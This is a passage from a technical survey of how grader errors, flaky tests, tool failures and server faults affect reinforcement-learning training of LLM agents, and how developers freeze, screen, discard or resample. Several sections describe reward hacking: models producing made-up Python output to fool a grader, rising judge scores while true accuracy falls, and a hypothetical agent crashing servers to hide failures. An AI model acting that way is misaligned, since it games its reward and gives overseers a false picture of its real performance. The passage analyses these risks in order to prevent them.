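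$$\begin{cases}A&\text{with probability }(1-\delta_-)(1-\delta_+),\\-A&\text{with probability }\delta_-\delta_+,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With 50% false failures and 5% false passes, half the groups provide no comparison, but only 2.5% provide a reversed one. The best score in that setting was 0.896, almost the same as without noise. This result, from a single run, suggests that losing half the comparisons does little harm if training is long enough.

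### Errors that the model can learn to cause

Random flips occur at a fixed rate, whatever the model does. Many real graders make *systematic* errors, which depend on the content of the response, so their rate can change as the model learns. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds by training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. The same was true when the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

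Systematic false passes did much more damage. When the grader also accepted answers that were close but wrong, the rate of false passes rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps and learning stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code followed by made-up output, and their true success rate fell almost to zero. This kind of collapse could happen even if false passes were very rare at the start, so measuring $J$ before training would not have revealed the danger.

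Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the tests with a language model that judged the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best true score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.704, and the true score later declined while the judge's grades kept rising. They did only one run with each judge.

But a persistent error is not always easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests and once with about a hundred other tests per task. The original tests consistently accept some wrong programs, and these false passes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, however, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75, averaged over five runs each. The rate of false passes did not grow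 during training, and the wrong programs contained ordinary mistakes with no trick in common. A larger model or a longer run might still find a trick that exploits the tests.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from grading errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. It also reports that some models tolerate purely random errors better than others. In one study, flipping the rewards of 40% of mathematics questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4. Another study, with a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

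Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen. A model that improves without useful rewards will look very tolerant of noisy ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B once gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why the families differ.

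### Failing tools

The experiments so far altered only the grade, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* altered what happened during the task. Its agent, based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, planned trips in a simulated environment called TravelPlanner. It used six tools to search a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and so on, then wrote an itinerary that had to respect a budget and other constraints. During training, each tool call failed with a fixed probability and returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The agent made five passes through 1,000 training tasks, with eight attempts per task in each pass, and was then tested on 1,000 other tasks without these tool failures.

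Without failures, the agent solved 48.2% of the test tasks. Failure rates up to 5% changed the test results only slightly. At 10%, learning was slower and less stable, and the agent did clearly worse on every measure. The comparison seems to use one training run per failure rate, so it could have missed a small loss at 5%.

These percentages apply to each call, so they are not comparable with those for flipped grades. Before this training, the agent had learned from example attempts that averaged about nine calls. With nine calls, a 5% failure rate affects 37% of attempts and a 10% rate affects 61%. By this measure, the agent tolerated quite a lot of noise.

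Youden's index does not describe this experiment well, because nobody altered the grades. If a fault spoils an itinerary, the grader correctly rejects it, so $J$ stays at 1 while learning gets worse. The theory can still be applied if a fatal fault is treated as a false failure. If every failed call ruined the attempt, nine calls at a 10% failure rate would leave 39% of the difference in reward between good and bad plans. Flipping 30% of groups leaves about the same share, 40%, but lowered the coding model's score by only about 2 points. The agent in this experiment could recover from many failed calls, so it probably kept more than 39% of the difference, yet its performance clearly fell.

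Some of the gap probably comes from the number of attempts, which was 40 per task here and more than 500 in the coding experiment. The two kinds of noise also affect training differently. A flipped grade doesn't change the attempt itself, and the next time the model writes the same correct program, the grade will probably be right. But a failed tool call changes what the agent sees and does next, so it may prevent a success that would otherwise have followed. The paper's explanation is that these failures leave the agent with too few successes to learn from.

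Faults can leave many more groups without a single success. The agent solved 12.2% of tasks before this stage of training. If only complete success counted, all eight attempts would fail in 35% of groups. If 61% of attempts also contained a fault, and a fault halved the chance of success, the success rate would fall to 8.5% and 49% of groups would contain no success. The actual reward gave partial credit, which would have reduced the effect.

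When a call fails, whatever the agent does after the error message also becomes training data. The message described the tool as unavailable, although the next call would usually have worked, so an agent could learn to give up on a useful tool. It could also learn to retry, which would not improve its score on a test without failures.

### From short answers to long tasks

The central result of the theory carries over to agents. If training does not divide by the standard deviation, errors at fixed rates only multiply the average update, as in Sakib's result for false failures. The factor here is $J$, regardless of the number of actions in the trajectory. The tolerance measured on coding problems is much less likely to carry over. In the agent training run of Mehta and colleagues, a typical task came up only once, with eight attempts. If a shared error reversed the grades of that group, no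 later attempts at the task would correct what the agent had learned about it.

Tool failures also penalise methods that need more calls, and in long tasks even a low failure rate can reverse a preference. If any failed call ruined the attempt and calls failed 5% of the time, the careful method would lose its lead over the hasty one once it needed eight more calls. At a 1% failure rate it would take 41 more calls, a realistic number for an agent that runs its tests often. Real agents recover from many failures, so the reversal would take more extra calls than this.

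Direct evidence on long tasks is scarce. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of the graders used for agents, but no study that measured how those graders' errors affect training. The travel experiment is the closest substitute, but it tests tool failures rather than grader errors and has only about nine calls per attempt. At the failure rate that caused clear harm, an attempt with nine calls would contain 0.9 failures on average. If the harm depends on the number of failures per attempt, a failure rate of only 1.4% per call would do as much harm to an agent that makes 64 calls.

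## Removing avoidable randomness before it reaches the reward

Some of this randomness comes from how developers built the environment, so they can remove it before training starts. If a test downloads the newest version of a package, they can store one version and serve it every time. They can also leave out tasks whose tests give inconsistent results, and discard attempts that a server fault has ruined. But each of these measures can also distort what the agent learns.

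### Freezing the environment

Every attempt starts from a *container image*, a stored copy of the operating system, the software and the repository. Developers usually request an image by name, but the contents can change when someone publishes an update under the same name. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service that runs such containers for agent training at Amazon. For their training runs, they requested each image by a hash of its contents, so that an attempt and its later grading started from identical copies.

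Packages that the agent installs during an attempt also need to stay the same throughout training. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, all installation requests go to a local mirror, which holds every package as it was when the task entered the training set. An install command then returns the same files even if the package's developers have released a new version.

When a test contacts a website, the system records each request and reply while the reference solution runs, then replays the replies during training. A new request gets a recorded reply only if its method, address and content match. If nothing matches, the system reports an error and the developers drop the task. This works much better for tests, which tend to send the same requests each time, than for web agents. A web agent rarely words a search the same way in two attempts, and the recording has no reply to a new query.

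Files and databases also have to return to their starting state. The simplest way is to create a new container for every attempt and every grading. Reusing a container saves time but is easy to get wrong. Yan and colleagues point out that Git's commands for undoing changes do not restore everything a grading run can alter. Their service therefore also compares installed packages, system folders, environment variables, the time zone and running processes with a record made at the start, then restores the container or deletes it.

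The remaining settings can change verdicts. When Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified under different execution conditions, 15 got different verdicts, including 11 when the tests had no network access. The code was the same each time, so the differences are measurement error. Before each grading, their service now compares the hash seed, time zone, network access, and processor and memory limits with the values the developers declared.

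Freezing an environment can turn a random error into a persistent one. Ding and colleagues tested this on Go tasks from SWE-Bench Pro by cutting off the network and supplying a store of the packages that the reference solution needs. The reference solution passed on all 11 selected tasks. But of 15 other solutions that the official grader had accepted, six failed in every run because the store lacked package versions they needed. All six passed once the researchers added them.

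Such a solution fails every time with the frozen store, whereas with a network connection it fails only if the download fails. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected trouble, so six in 15 doesn't estimate how common the problem is. In a broader sample, where they only cut off the network, none of the 59 affected solutions failed, though the true failure rate could still be almost 5%.

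Developers usually check a new environment by confirming that the reference solution passes the tests and the unchanged code fails them. Yan and colleagues run this check on every task, and it caught two tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests passed on the unchanged code. It would not have caught the missing packages, which developers can find only by trying several correct solutions that differ from the reference.

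### Screening out unstable tasks

Some randomness remains after freezing, such as the order in which parallel processes finish. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* therefore used its three runs of each reference solution to reject candidate tasks with inconsistent results. This removed 6.8% of SWE-Gym candidates (166 tasks, leaving 2,272) and 9.4% of SWE-rebench candidates.

How much such a filter misses depends on the number of runs. If the tests fail on correct code with probability $q$, then $n$ independent runs all agree with probability

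$$(1-q)^n+q^n.$$

For $q=0.05$ and $n=3$ this is 0.857, the 86% mentioned earlier.

| Failure rate on correct code | Passes 3 runs | Passes 10 runs | Passes 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 55% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 5% |
| 20% | 52% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The tasks that slip through can still do harm. A test that fails 5% of the time creates a false contrast in 34% of groups of eight correct attempts. Catching 95% of such tests takes 59 runs per task, which may be practical. Yan and colleagues needed about 4 to 8 minutes of container time per task to check one reference solution and one empty one, so 59 runs would take at most a few hours per task and wouldn't use the processors that run the model.

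Retrying lets in unreliable tests that screening would keep out. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failing reference solution up to ten times. If a single pass were enough for admission, a test that fails half the time would have a more than 99.9% chance of being admitted.

Running the reference solution more times also can't reveal instability that only other solutions trigger. For example, an agent's correct code may be slightly slower than the reference and sometimes exceed a time limit that the reference never comes near.

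Screening also changes what the agent practises. Code that deals with networks, clocks or parallel processes probably has more unstable tests than other code, so a strict filter would remove more of it. Repairing tasks keeps that code in the training set. For instance, fixing the hash seed and time zone should stabilise most of the inconsistent SWE-Gym tasks. The developers would then have to confirm that the reference solution passes with those values, or they would again have made the error permanent.

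### Discarding attempts that the infrastructure spoiled

Servers also fail during training. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that spent a long time adjusting its learning algorithm because training kept crashing or improved only slowly. When the team checked a sample of early attempts, about 16% contained a fault caused by the sandbox. Nearly full disks had slowed the machines so much that 6% to 7% of attempts timed out, and incorrect environment variables had corrupted the verdicts on roughly another 6% to 7%. In the worst cases, the agent received empty replies for about 40 steps after a single error.

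Repairs brought the fault rate below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often as before. The team was also developing a new version of its model at the time, so other changes may have contributed. Still, preventing a fault is better than discarding the attempt afterwards, because no computation is wasted and nobody has to work out what caused the failure.

An undetected fault can also mislead the agent. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into a training run with a probability of only 0.5%. Because attempts had many steps, this affected about 9% of them and visibly changed the agent's progress. In another example, an agent mistook an inserted out-of-memory error for part of the problem in the code and never got to the real bug.

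For the faults that remain, developers need a rule about which attempts to discard. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that writes Python to operate simulated everyday apps, and based their rule on what caused the fault. If the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory, they counted the attempt as a failure and gave it a reward of 0. They dropped the attempt if they could tell from the server's records that the server was at fault, for example because a neighbouring attempt had used up the machine's memory.

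They drop it before computing the group average, and the order matters. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, three fail, and a server fault ends the last one.

| Treatment of the spoiled attempt | Group mean | Each pass | Each real failure | Spoiled attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Drop it after computing the mean | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | none |
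| Drop it before computing the mean | 0.57 | +0.43 | −0.57 | none |

Only the third treatment removes the fault completely. Dropping the attempt after computing the mean avoids penalizing the agent's actions in it, but the false zero still lowers the average that the other seven attempts are compared with. Their advantages then add up to +0.5, so on balance the group reinforces whatever the agent did in them.

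In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) do the same when training agents through complex harnesses such as Claude Code. They exclude attempts with an explicit sandbox failure, such as a container that did not start, from both the group average and the update.

An attempt can still be used after a fault during grading, because the agent's code no longer changes once submitted and the grader can run again. Yan and colleagues retry the grading after a recognised infrastructure failure, and sample a new attempt only if no retry produces a verdict.

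Pu and colleagues report that before they stabilised their servers, training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks solved, while similar runs afterwards reached 73% to 74%. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from discarding spoiled attempts and how much from having fewer faults.

### How discarding can hide a method's cost

Dropping an attempt because of a fault has the same effect, apart from scaling, as giving it the average reward of the rest of its group. In both cases its advantage is zero and the others keep theirs. This is fair if the agent had nothing to do with the fault. If the agent's choices made the fault more likely, the agent gets an average reward for an attempt that should have counted as a failure.

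Suppose an agent has to process a large file. It can load the whole file at once, which often makes the container run out of memory, or read it in pieces. The agent tries each method half the time.

| | Load everything at once | Read in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Success rate without a crash | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average reward if a crash counts as 0 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
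| Average reward if crashes are dropped | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Reading in pieces works more often, and training would favour it if crashes counted as failures. Dropping the crashed attempts leaves an average reward of 0.67, which gives loading everything an advantage of +0.13 and reading in pieces −0.07. Training then teaches the agent to load everything, even though that method crashes half the time.

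The rule of Pu and colleagues is meant to prevent this by counting crashes that the agent caused as failures, but the server's records do not always show the cause. In the example, if a fraction $m$ of the crashes is wrongly blamed on the server, loading everything has an average reward of $0.40/(1-0.5m)$ and reading in pieces has an average of $0.588/(1-0.02m)$. Loading everything has the higher average once $m$ exceeds about 0.66. Occasional mistakes would therefore do no lasting harm here, but a smaller $m$ could reverse the preference between methods with more similar success rates.

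An agent that can cause such a crash could also hide its failures. Suppose it succeeds in 60% of attempts and can often tell when one is going badly. If it submits bad work, it gets a negative advantage, but if it crashes the server, the attempt is discarded. Each failed submission makes submitting less likely in that situation and the alternatives more likely, including the crash, even though crashing never gets a positive advantage. If the agent eventually crashed every failing attempt, its measured success rate would be 100% while its real one was still 60%.

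Pu and colleagues do not report an agent that learned to do this. They acknowledge that their way of assigning blame is a heuristic, and that a crash wrongly blamed on the server would make the group's results look too good. They did not record how many attempts they discarded, so nobody can estimate the bias in their results. They suggest training again with every discarded attempt counted as a failure to see how much the result changes.

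Discarding attempts based on a problem's symptoms is riskier than discarding them based on its cause. Song and colleagues also drop any attempt whose record of model calls splits into too many branches, since this usually means the model or the harness got stuck repeating failed steps. A step can be repeated because the agent wrote a malformed tool call, so the rule may remove failures that the agent should have learned from.

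An attempt interrupted by a fault can be resumed instead of dropped. Zhou and colleagues built a system that takes snapshots of the container's files and running processes together with the agent's conversation. It tries to take them while the model is writing its next response and the container is idle. After a fault, the attempt continues from the last snapshot, which saves most of the work. It is still necessary to determine whether the agent caused the fault, because otherwise an agent that crashed the container would get a second try without penalty.

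### Which randomness to keep

Removing every fault would leave the agent unprepared for real use, where tools fail and customers contradict themselves. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such problems by adding noise to existing tests of tool use and search. *User noise* makes a customer's requests vague, contradictory or long-winded. *Tool noise* makes tools fail, cut off their output, or return wrong or irrelevant information. A language model writes the noise, following instructions the researchers tuned to lower a strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable.

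On τ²-bench, a successor of τ-bench, the models' average success rate was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. Across all tests and both kinds of noise, success fell by about a fifth of its original level. These losses are probably larger than ordinary faults would cause, because the researchers tuned the noise to be harmful.

Tool noise also changed the models' ranking on τ²-bench. Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning did best without noise, at 87%, but fell to 56% with it. GPT-5.2 fell only from 81% to 61% and took the lead. Coping with faults therefore seems to be partly a separate skill, which training in a perfect environment may not teach.

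*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach agents to handle noise directly, using a method called NoisyAgent. Each task gets 64 attempts. At first they all run in a clean environment, and later up to half of them get user or tool noise. Whenever the success rate with one kind of noise comes within 5 percentage points of the clean rate, the method increases the amount and severity of that kind.

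The method compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. Suppose 60% of clean attempts and 30% of noisy ones succeed. Against a shared average of 0.45, clean attempts would have an average advantage of +0.15 and noisy ones −0.15, only because of their environments. With separate averages, both average advantages would be zero.

The table shows success rates averaged over the six domains in the noisy versions of τ²-bench and VitaBench, a test that includes food delivery and travel. The training without noise used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that NoisyAgent builds on.

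| Model | Before training | Trained without noise | Trained with NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Both models improved in all six domains compared with GSPO. However, the training and test noise were of nearly the same kinds, and some of the same researchers designed both. The result shows that agents can learn to handle the kinds of faults they are trained on, but it's weaker evidence that they would handle new kinds.

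Chen and colleagues also report gains on the tests without noise, whereas in the travel-planning experiment a 10% rate of tool failures lowered performance on a clean test. The travel-planning agent had only eight attempts per task in each pass, all exposed to the same failure rate from the start. NoisyAgent keeps at least half of its 64 attempts clean and adds noise gradually, which probably preserves enough successes to learn from.

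Developers can grade an agent reliably and still let it practise handling faults. KwaiKAT accepts a coding environment only if its test results are reproducible, but deliberately exposes the agent to missing packages, failed commands and cut-off output while it works, so that it learns to carry on.

Randomness is part of the task if the agent will face it once deployed and can respond to it or avoid it. It is part of the measurement if it changes how finished work is judged, or if it comes only from the training system and the agent could not have prevented it.

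| Event | Belongs to | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden test gives different verdicts on the same code | Measurement | Repair or reject the task |
| A test that the agent runs itself is flaky | Task | Keep it |
| A tool times out, as it does in use | Task | Keep it, at a realistic rate |
| A simulated customer gives vague answers | Task | Keep it |
| Another attempt uses up the machine's memory | Measurement | Prevent it, or drop the attempt |
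| The agent exceeds a memory limit that also applies in use | Task | Count it as a failure |

How often a fault occurs matters as well as what kind it is. If 1% of tool calls time out in deployment but 10% do in training because the servers are overloaded, the extra timeouts are measurement noise, even though the agent can't tell them apart from the others.

Faults that developers keep on purpose still make some attempts luckier than others. Even within the noisy half of a NoisyAgent group, one attempt may lose a tool reply it needed while another loses one it did not need. The difference between their rewards then reflects this luck as well as the agent's choices.

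## Repeating the grading or the rest of the task

Some luck remains even in a well-built environment. Developers can reduce its effect by repeating part of a task and averaging the results. They can rerun the grader on the finished work, restore the environment to an earlier step and have the agent continue from there, or start the whole attempt over. Restarting earlier averages over more of the randomness but takes more computation.

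| What is repeated | What stays the same | What the repetition averages over | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | The finished work | Random grading errors | The expected grade of that work |
| Continuation from a saved state | Everything before that state | Later actions, later events and grading | The value of that state |
| Whole attempt | The task and the policy | All actions, all events and grading | The value of the starting state |

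If a server crashed at step 10, every continuation from step 150 inherits the crash. Only new attempts average over it.

### Grading the same work several times

Suppose a grader makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, on correct and wrong work alike, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. A majority of three gradings is wrong if at least two of them are:

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

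Other rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The last column gives Youden's index $J$, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong work.

| Rule | Correct work failed | Wrong work passed | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Pass if any of three passes | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |
| Pass only if all three pass | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.73 |

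A pipeline that reruns only the failures uses the third rule, any-pass. Measured by $J$, its extra gradings make the reward worse than a single grading would. The effect is greatest on hard tasks. If only 5% of attempts are correct, 68% of passes are false with a single grading, 84% under the any-pass rule and 35% under the majority rule.

The any-pass rule makes sense if wrong work almost never passes by accident. If a single grading fails 10% of correct work, the any-pass rule has a higher $J$ than the majority rule only when a single grading passes less than about 0.9% of wrong work. Rerunning a grading because the server's records show a fault, as Yan and colleagues do, is different because the decision does not depend on the verdict.

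Taking the majority of three gradings requires only 2.18 gradings on average in this example, because the third can't change the verdict if the first two agree. But the method relies on the grader being right more often than not. If a test fails one particular correct solution 60% of the time, a single grading passes it 40% of the time and a majority of three only 35%. With enough gradings, the majority would almost always reject it, turning a random error into a persistent one.

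Training can also use the average of the three gradings as the reward, which leaves the expected reward unchanged and cuts the grading variance to a third. However, averaging works badly when training divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight correct attempts, at least one of the 24 gradings is wrong 92% of the time. If exactly one is wrong, that attempt gets a reward of 2/3 and the others get 1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, so the attempt receives −2.47, the same as if its reward had been 0. Majority verdicts create a false contrast in only 20% of such groups, compared with 57% for single gradings.

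All these figures assume independent errors, and three gradings in a row on the same overloaded machine are not independent. If the errors of any two gradings have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average of $m$ gradings is

$$\sigma_g^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of one. With $\rho=0.5$, three gradings reduce it by a third instead of two thirds, and no number of gradings can reduce it by more than half. Spreading the gradings over different machines and times should help.

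### How many gradings to buy

Every extra grading uses up resources that could have gone to another attempt. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance between attempts in their expected grade, $c_a$ the cost of an attempt and $c_g$ the cost of a grading. With a budget $C$ and $m$ gradings per attempt, one can afford $n=C/(c_a+mc_g)$ attempts, and their average reward has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{m}\right)=\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{m}\right)(c_a+mc_g).$$

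Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on $m$. The term $m\sigma_a^2c_g$ grows with the number of gradings, while $\sigma_g^2c_a/m$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2\,c_a}{\sigma_a^2\,c_g}}.$$

The same number is roughly right for the training update, whose variance is approximately proportional to the variance of the reward.

Take an agent that succeeds half the time and the grader with 10% errors. The expected grade is 0.9 for correct work and 0.1 for wrong work, so $\sigma_a^2=0.16$, and each grading adds $\sigma_g^2=0.9\times0.1=0.09$. For the costs, we can use the timings in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, where a batch of 64 attempts took 78.0 seconds to generate and 9.4 seconds to test, a ratio of 8.3. Then

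$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{0.09\times8.3}{0.16}}\approx2.2.$$

Grading each attempt twice reduces the variance by 9% for the same budget, while grading it five times is slightly worse than grading it once. If an attempt cost 100 times as much as a grading, seven or eight gradings would be best, reducing the variance by 27%. If the grader failed 2% of correct work and never passed wrong work, one grading would be enough at the lower cost ratio, and a second would reduce the variance by only 1% at the higher ratio. Regrading is worthwhile mainly when attempts are long and the grader is noisy.

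To use the formula, developers have to measure the two variances separately. *Thomson* (2026) describes a way to do this for rewards from a language-model judge. The method is to score the same answers repeatedly, treat the variance between scores of the same answer as the judge's noise, and compare it with the spread between different answers. The spread of rewards within a group can't be used for this because it combines both variances.

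### Saving and restoring an environment

Continuing an attempt from the middle requires recreating the state at that point, which is harder than copying the conversation. As Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, agents change files, install packages and start services, and their later commands depend on all these changes.

A snapshot stores the consequences of earlier events. Rerunning all the earlier commands in a fresh container may produce a different state, because chance can affect each command again. For example, a download that failed the first time may succeed on the rerun.

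Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* why a snapshot must capture files and running processes at the same moment. If a rollback restores only the files, a running program still holds in memory what it read from files that no longer exist. If it restores only the program, the program finds files that have changed since the snapshot. The conversation must also return to the same point, or the agent will remember edits that the environment doesn't contain.

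DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. For files, it makes the current layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For processes, it keeps a frozen copy and starts new copies from it. In coding tasks, a save took about 11 milliseconds and a restore about 2. The save fitted into the time the model needed to write its next response. Copying the files and rerunning the commands took 14 seconds. DeltaBox also saves the state before a test runs and restores it afterwards, so that files left over from one grading don't affect the next.

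If saving and restoring the environment's state takes little compute, one could measure the luck in a single event directly. In the 200-step attempt described earlier, a service call failed and the chance of success fell from 0.9 to 0.1. We could restore the state before the call ten times, each time repeating the call and letting the agent finish, and then run ten continuations from the state after the failure. Subtracting the first group's average success from the second's estimates the luck term of −0.8 with a standard error of about 0.13. But this takes 20 continuations for one step of 200, and the estimate is wrong if the outage continues during the repeats.

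### Comparing an action with an alternative

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses far fewer continuations. It makes eight attempts per task, like GRPO, and selects up to four steps in each attempt at which the model was uncertain what to do, with a preference for edits and shell commands over reading files. For each selected step, it restores the state just before it, samples a different action and has the agent continue to the end. If $\tau$ is the real attempt and $\tilde\tau_t$ the alternative one, the real action gets the credit

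$$\hat A_t=R(\tau)-R(\tilde\tau_t).$$

All other steps keep the reward minus the group mean. The agent trains only on the real attempts, and the alternatives serve only as comparisons.

On average, this contrast is $Q(s,a)$ minus the average $Q$ of the alternatives. It is not quite the advantage, because the value $V(s)$ also includes the action that the agent really took. If the alternatives keep their relative probabilities under the policy, then

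$$Q(s,a)-V(s)=\bigl(1-\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{alt}}\bigr).$$

In the service example, the careful method has an advantage of +0.15 but an average contrast of $0.9-0.6=+0.3$. The contrast exaggerates the effect of actions the agent usually takes, although the training method that uses it skips steps where the choice was nearly certain.

A single contrast is very noisy. If the agent chose the careful method and the alternative is the hasty one, the contrast is +1 with probability 0.36, −1 with probability 0.06 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.33, compared with 0.09 for the reward of the careful method alone. Averaging $K$ continuations of the alternative reduces the variance to $0.09+0.24/K$. The 0.09 remains because the real action has only one continuation. With $K=2$, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by 25% in this example. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* measured an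 improvement of 21%, whereas halving all the noise variance would have given 41%.

The paper also derives when the contrast is less noisy than GRPO's credit. Let $X$ be the real reward, $Y$ the reward of the alternative and $\bar Y$ the group mean. Among comparable situations, the contrast has the lower variance if

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)>\tfrac12\bigl(\operatorname{Var}(Y)-\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)\bigr)+\operatorname{Cov}(X,\bar Y).$$

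If every reward has variance $v$ and the eight attempts are unrelated, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12(v-v/8)+v/8\approx0.56v$. The real and alternative attempts share only their past, so the state before the step must explain more than half the variance of the result. That is plausible late in a long attempt but not near its start. The measured covariance rose from 0.044 to 0.128 during training, which meets this simplified condition only if $v$ was below about 0.08 early on and 0.23 at the end. The paper acknowledges that its measurements do not prove the condition.

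The method still worked well. Two versions of Qwen3-14B were each trained for 40 hours on the same eight GPUs, including the time for all the continuations. Averaged over three runs, the version trained with contrasts solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, and the version trained with ordinary GRPO solved 36.7%. The GRPO version made 37,824 attempts in that time, and the version with contrasts made 24,000. The GRPO attempts formed more groups than there were training tasks, so some tasks had to be repeated, and the GRPO version might have improved more with new ones.

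The result also depends on snapshots having low overhead. In shorter single runs, the lead was 2.8 points with the actual overhead of saving, restoring and replaying. It fell to 1.4 points when that overhead doubled and disappeared when it quadrupled.

Part of the gain might have come from better solutions found in the continuations. To check this, the researchers trained another version that used the same continuations to replace a real attempt whenever an alternative scored higher. With equal computation and three runs each, this version reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for the contrasts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the more precise credit.

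### When the environment is random

The proof behind the contrast assumes a *deterministic* environment, in which every difference between the two continuations comes from the agent. The training tasks were nearly deterministic because the researchers had removed tasks with inconsistent tests and frozen the package downloads.

In a random environment, the contrast is still right on average if every continuation draws its events from the same probabilities, but luck in either continuation also affects it. Suppose the service is down in the real attempt and up in the alternative. The careful method then succeeds with probability 0.5 and the hasty one with probability 0.75, so the contrast averages −0.25 and penalises the better choice. Using the same random events in both continuations would prevent this error. A systematic difference between them is worse, because extra continuations won't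 correct it. For example, if replays run when the servers are less busy, the alternatives will look too good.

In an appendix to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, the researchers tested the effect of imperfect replays by replacing the outputs of a fraction of the replayed steps with outputs drawn from recorded reruns.

| Replayed steps with a substituted output | 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation per selected step | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
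| Two continuations per selected step | 36.6% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

GRPO reached 33.4%, so with 10% of the outputs substituted, the method's lead fell from 2.8 to 1.4 points with one continuation per step and from 3.2 to 2.0 points with two. Each figure comes from a single run, and the main results varied between runs by 0.6 to 0.8 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The injected noise was also roughly symmetric and shifted the average credit by at most 0.02, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of an outage that hits one continuation and not the other.

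Examining more decisions also worked better than examining one decision more carefully. With four continuations per attempt, the agent reached 36.2% when the continuations covered four steps, 35.8% when they covered two and 35.0% when they covered one. These are also single runs, but they fit the allocation formula, which favours new cases over repeats when the cases differ a lot.

### Sampling future conversations

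A conversation with a simulated user is much easier to restore, because its state is usually just text. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used this to train an assistant to ask useful questions. A clarifying question may get no reward by itself, since it doesn't answer the request, but it can lead to a better answer two turns later.

Each reply was scored by continuing the conversation with a simulated user three times, for up to two more turns. The simulated user knew the goal but was instructed to make vague requests and occasional mistakes. Each continuation received a score for the result and for how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length. The average of the three scores estimates the reply's value, taking into account variation in both the simulated user's behavior and the assistant's later replies.

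Three samples give only a rough estimate. If one reply leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, and only success counts, three continuations of each will rank the replies correctly 54% of the time, tie them 28% of the time and reverse them 18% of the time. A single continuation of each would rank them correctly 36% of the time.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on document editing, coding and mathematics. The version trained with online comparisons of replies solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model with instructions to ask questions. On coding, the pass rate rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. On document editing, looking ahead worked better than scoring each reply immediately. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model, and the work took 10.4% less time.

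The human results matter because resampling cannot correct the simulator's biases. If simulated users always supply missing details when asked, questions that real customers would ignore will score too high in every sampled future. Similarly, because of the two-turn limit, no number of samples will include a benefit that arrives on the third turn.

### Limits of repetition

Persistent errors, such as a test that always rejects a valid solution, survive new continuations and new attempts just as they survive regrading.

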